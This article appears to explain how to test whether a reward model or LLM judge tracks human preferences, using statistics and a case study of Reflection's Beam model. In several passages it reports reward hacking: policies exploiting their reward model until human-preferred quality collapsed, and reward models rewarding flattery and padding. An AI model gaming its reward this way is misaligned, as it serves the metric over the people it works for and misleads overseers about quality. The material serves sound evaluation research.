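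A reward can agree with people well on average but poorly on some replies. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of items. On those items, a language-model judge's agreement with them was 0.93 for a two-way verdict, and it was lower on items where the annotators agreed less. A test set of clear cases will therefore make a reward look better than it would on ordinary conversations.

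High agreement between several language models can't replace human ratings. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three judge models had a kappa of 0.835 over 77,481 decisions, so replacing one with another would change little, but all three could be biased towards long answers.

### 3. Correlate, and give an interval

A correlation from a small sample can be far from the true one. To get a 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ replies, statisticians convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal,

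$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

then add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ and convert both ends back. For $r = 0.20$ and 100 replies, $z$ is 0.203 and the margin is 0.199, so the interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.38. Under the bell-curve assumption, that means the reward could order anywhere from 50% to 62% of pairs correctly.

| Replies or systems | Interval for $r = 0.20$ | Interval for $r = 0.60$ |
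|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.49 to 0.74 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 50 | −0.08 to 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

FED's scores correlated at 0.59 with the overall ratings of the ten chatbots, but a correlation across only ten chatbots is weak evidence on its own. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) validated its judges on 50 samples. The scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people's judgements at 0.34 for whether a reply had the right intention and 0.35 for style. The confidence interval for the 0.34 runs from 0.07 to 0.56, so the judge could be nearly useless or fairly good. The paper also gives examples of reward hacking by models trained on such judges.

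The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but five replies to the same message are not. A bootstrap avoids this problem. A program draws 100 conversations at random from a set of 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the replies to each conversation together, and recomputes the correlation. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same method can compare two rewards by computing the difference between their correlations in every draw.

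A p-value is much less informative than a confidence interval. Ji and colleagues note that a significant correlation is only evidence that the true correlation isn't zero. With 1,000 replies, a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the usual 5% level, even though it corresponds to ordering only about 52% of pairs correctly.

### 4. Check whether a few very bad systems carry the result

Almost any score can be used to tell a terrible chatbot from the others. If a test includes one or two terrible chatbots, the score's correlation with human ratings can be high even when it can't rank the remaining systems correctly. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this problem in the results of an annual machine translation competition. They compared scores with human ratings before and after removing outliers, the systems that people rated far from the rest.

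| Score | Languages | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU | English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU | Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| YiSi-2 | English to Russian | −0.77 | 0.13 |

On English to German, YiSi-2's entire correlation with human judgement came from two of the 22 systems. But removing outliers can also raise a score's correlation, as in the last two rows, because the score had rated a bad system too highly. Leaving that system out hides a real error, so researchers should report the correlation with and without outliers.

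To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues take the median of the human ratings and each system's distance from it. They multiply the median distance by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and remove any system more than 2.5 of these units from the median. Suppose six chatbots have ratings of 1.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5. The median is 3.25, the median distance is 0.15 and the unit is 0.22, so the worst chatbot is about 10 units from the median and is removed. A cutoff of 2.5 ordinary standard deviations from the average would miss it, because the bad chatbot inflates the standard deviation too. With six systems, none can be more than 2.04 standard deviations from the average.

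They look for outliers only in the human ratings. A system with high human ratings and a low score may also stand out on a graph, but removing it would hide an error in the score.

The outlier rule misses another common pattern, in which half the systems are good and half are bad. It removes none of the ten chatbots in Ji and colleagues' study, since the furthest is only 1.1 units from the median, even though two weak designs filled the bottom four places. A developer should therefore also check correlations within each group, or count how often the score orders pairs of similar systems correctly. Splitting the systems usually leaves few in each group, which makes the results unstable. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 1 for those ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four.

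Mathur and colleagues also checked how well differences in metric scores matched differences in human ratings. A lead of one or two BLEU points, typical of improvements published then, reflected a real difference in human ratings only about half the time. A similar check on a reward model would show how large a lead in reward has to be before people notice a difference.

Turn-level tests need the same check for gibberish and irrelevant replies, as in the job-interview example.

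### 5. Hold length and style constant

A reward model may match people's choices mainly because both tend to favour longer replies. Suppose that people prefer the longer reply in 650 of 1,000 pairs, and a reward model agrees with them in 85% of those pairs. In the other 350, where people prefer the shorter reply, it agrees with them only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its overall accuracy is 71%, but this falls to 65% if the two groups are given equal weight. A rule that always picks the longer reply would get 65% overall and 50% with equal weights.

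The same split works for bullet points, headings or a cheerful opening. To test several features at once, a developer can fit a regression that predicts people's choices from differences in length and formatting, then check whether adding the reward improves its predictions on new pairs. If it doesn't, length and formatting alone predict those choices just as well.

Comparing only replies of equal length may understate how useful the reward is, because it also removes the credit that a longer reply deserves for containing more.

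A judge that compares two replies may also favour the one shown first. The simplest check is to run each comparison in both orders and count only the verdicts where the same reply wins both times.

### 6. Change one thing about a reply

Replies in an ordinary test set differ in many ways at once. To learn what the reward responds to, a developer can change one feature of a reply, then score it again and collect new human ratings. The figures below are invented. The original reply is the one from the job-interview example that offers to go through a dreaded question.

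| Change to the reply | Change in people's rating | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced so that it makes no sense | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| "You're brilliant, and any company would be lucky to have you" added | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| The offer of help repeated in other words | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Same meaning and tone, slightly different wording | 0.0 | +0.1 |

This reward correctly scores nonsense lower than sense, but it wrongly gives higher scores for flattery and padding. A program can make the first kind of edit with the method Ji and colleagues used to build their broken chatbot. The last row is a control. If a harmless rewording changed the score by a full point, the other changes would mean little.

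*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. The mismatch, or miscalibration, was more than 50% for vague language and for jargon. It was also substantial for length and sycophancy, but only about 15% for structured formatting, which both people and the reward models liked. Language models acting as judges had similar faults. A developer who tested only for formatting could have concluded that these reward models were well calibrated.

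It is difficult to change one feature of a reply without changing others. A language model that adds flattery may also make the reply longer or improve its grammar. Having the same model rewrite both versions, with and without the flattery, removes some of these differences. The test also detects only the faults somebody thought to look for, and a policy trained on the reward can exploit others.

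### 7. Train on the reward and collect new ratings

A developer can begin with best-of-n sampling, since the calculations gave such different results for normal and very large errors. If people like the highest-scoring of 64 replies less than the highest-scoring of four, there is no point in training on that reward.

The full test is to train a policy on the reward and have new raters compare its replies with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. They should do this at several stages of training, because a single comparison at the end can't distinguish a steady gain from a rise followed by a fall.

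Such comparisons can require hundreds of ratings. If people truly prefer the trained model 60% of the time, a study needs about 190 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the study needs about 780. Finding no significant difference in 100 comparisons is therefore weak evidence that training did no harm.

### How Reflection tested its reward

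Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to carry out much of this procedure while training a large model. The evidence is the company's account of its own product. Two former DeepMind researchers founded the start-up in 2024, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Beam is its first model. It has 501 billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

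Reflection wanted Beam to give better answers in open-ended conversations. Annotators compared pairs of replies and rated them on nine attributes:

- safety
- correctness
- following constraints
- understanding the user's intent
- coverage of the whole request
- proactivity
- focus
- clarity
- tone

Five annotators labelled each pair, and the final label was the average of the labels from the three who agreed most. The company collected new labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, using replies from the latest version of the model and from comparable outside models. In a factor analysis, one quality factor was dominant and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference.

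However, the attributes that best predicted preference changed. Coverage had the most weight in comparisons of early versions, but focus mattered more in later ones. Suppose one reply scores 5 for coverage and 3 for focus, and another scores 4 for coverage and 5 for focus. With 80% of the weight on coverage, the first wins by 4.6 to 4.2. With 80% on focus, the second wins by 4.8 to 3.4. A reward model fitted only to the early labels would have kept rewarding Beam for replies that people no longer preferred.

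A quality can stop predicting which replies people prefer even if their values haven't changed. Once every reply covers the whole request, coverage can't explain why people prefer one to another, just as fluency stopped predicting ratings when all the chatbots were fluent. Whether or not values have changed, old labels are a poor guide to the choices a better model has to make.

The labels served to calibrate two separate language-model judges. One was the generative reward model used in training. It compared each reply with a fixed anchor reply and gave one of five verdicts, which became a reward between 0 and 1. The company also subtracted a penalty for length, because this reward model preferred longer answers. The other judge compared Beam with six models on 455 prompts, and Reflection converted the results into Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a model with a lead of $D$ points should win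 a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

of comparisons, so a lead of 44 points means winning about 56%.

The second judge proved useful. Under the first training recipe, Beam's Elo rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, a recent example of over-optimisation in a large model. After Reflection switched to stronger judges and anchors, the rating levelled off early instead. The company then fixed several forms of reward hacking, and the rating rose throughout training, so these changes seem to have worked.

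Beam finished about 44 points ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The judge predicted that people would prefer Beam in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.

Reflection also tried to predict which habits training would strengthen. Its equation is

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of replies with the habit, $L$ the log-odds of that share, and $g$ how far above the alternatives their reward lies, in standard deviations. The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes the speed of learning. If $g$ is positive the habit spreads, and if it is negative the habit dies out. A habit in 1% of replies starts growing about 25 times more slowly than an equally rewarded habit in half of them.

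The company fitted $\kappa\eta$ on one training run and measured the rest before training began. A related equation for the reward itself then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. This check takes little compute and can reveal problems before training. But both equations predict only what the reward will encourage, so human ratings are still needed to show whether people want it. A sample can also miss very rare habits. A habit that occurs once in 1,000 replies has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 500.

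### How strong the Beam evidence is

The close match between 56.5% and 56.3% is partly luck unless the sample was large. With 250 independent comparisons, about the size of one fortnightly batch, a measured 56.3% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 62%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take roughly 9,500 comparisons.

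This is also a system-level result, so a judge could choose the wrong reply in many individual pairs and still predict the overall share correctly if its errors in the two directions cancelled out. Even so, it is stronger evidence than a correlation on old replies, because the raters judged a model that had already gone through training.

Averaging only the three annotators who agree most makes people look more unanimous than they are. If five annotators simply chose between A and B, at least three would always agree, so every pair would get a unanimous label. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five annotators would still pick B about 32% of the time, and that label would look as certain as any other. Reflection's finer scale weakens the effect, but dropping two annotators still removes information about divided opinion. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*,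 all five annotators agreed on only a quarter of items, so this would affect most comparisons. A developer who wants a policy to retain several styles that different people like should keep all five ratings.

Reflection also reports that its second judge exceeded the agreement ceiling. It chose the judge's instructions by trying many versions and measuring their agreement with a subset of the human labels. The chosen version's agreement on that subset would be too high, because some versions do well by luck, so a fair figure requires labels that were not used to choose it. For example, if 100 versions each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best would score about 77% on 250 pairs. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

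The correlation of 0.95 between the main factor and preference could also reflect a halo effect, since the same annotators gave both kinds of rating. Because it is based on average ratings, it can't show that everyone weighs the nine attributes alike.

The largest gap is in longer conversations. For this part of the training, Reflection cut each conversation down to the user's first message, so the preference reward never covered a second reply and couldn't penalise Beam for forgetting what a user had said or repeating the same advice. Beam did learn from longer conversations in other ways, including by imitating dialogues with up to 32 turns. In *ToolTurns*, every assistant succeeded less often on each of the two follow-up requests than on the first request, so good first replies don't reliably predict how the rest of a conversation will go.

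Empathy wasn't one of the nine attributes either. The definitions of intent and tone cover parts of it, such as recognising implicit needs and not being condescending, but an annotator could give full marks to a reply that never acknowledges a user's grief. Another part of the reward might even discourage empathy. After training on tasks that required clarifying questions, Beam began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations, so Reflection added a penalty that reduced them. If the penalty also discouraged Beam from asking a bereaved user what they used to cook with their grandmother, scores on the nine attributes might not show it.

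The evidence in Reflection supports using the reward to improve first answers to general questions and requests for advice. Someone building a companion chatbot would need to repeat the test with whole conversations and ratings of empathy.

### What each test can and cannot show

| Test | What a good result supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| State the target and level | The comparison concerns the judgement the developer wants to follow | That this judgement is the right target |
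| Measure human agreement | The ratings are consistent enough to test a reward against | That raters are free of shared biases |
| Correlate, with an interval | The reward follows people on existing replies, within known limits | That it will do so on replies from a trained policy |
| Remove very bad systems or replies | The reward can rank competent systems or replies | That it can separate two nearly equal ones, if few comparisons remain |
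| Hold length and style constant | The reward measures something beyond length and formatting | Whether people's preference for longer replies is justified |
| Change one thing about a reply | The reward responds to that feature as people do | That it has no faults nobody thought to test |
| Train or select, then collect new ratings | People prefer the new replies, at that amount of training | That further training is safe, or that people benefit later |
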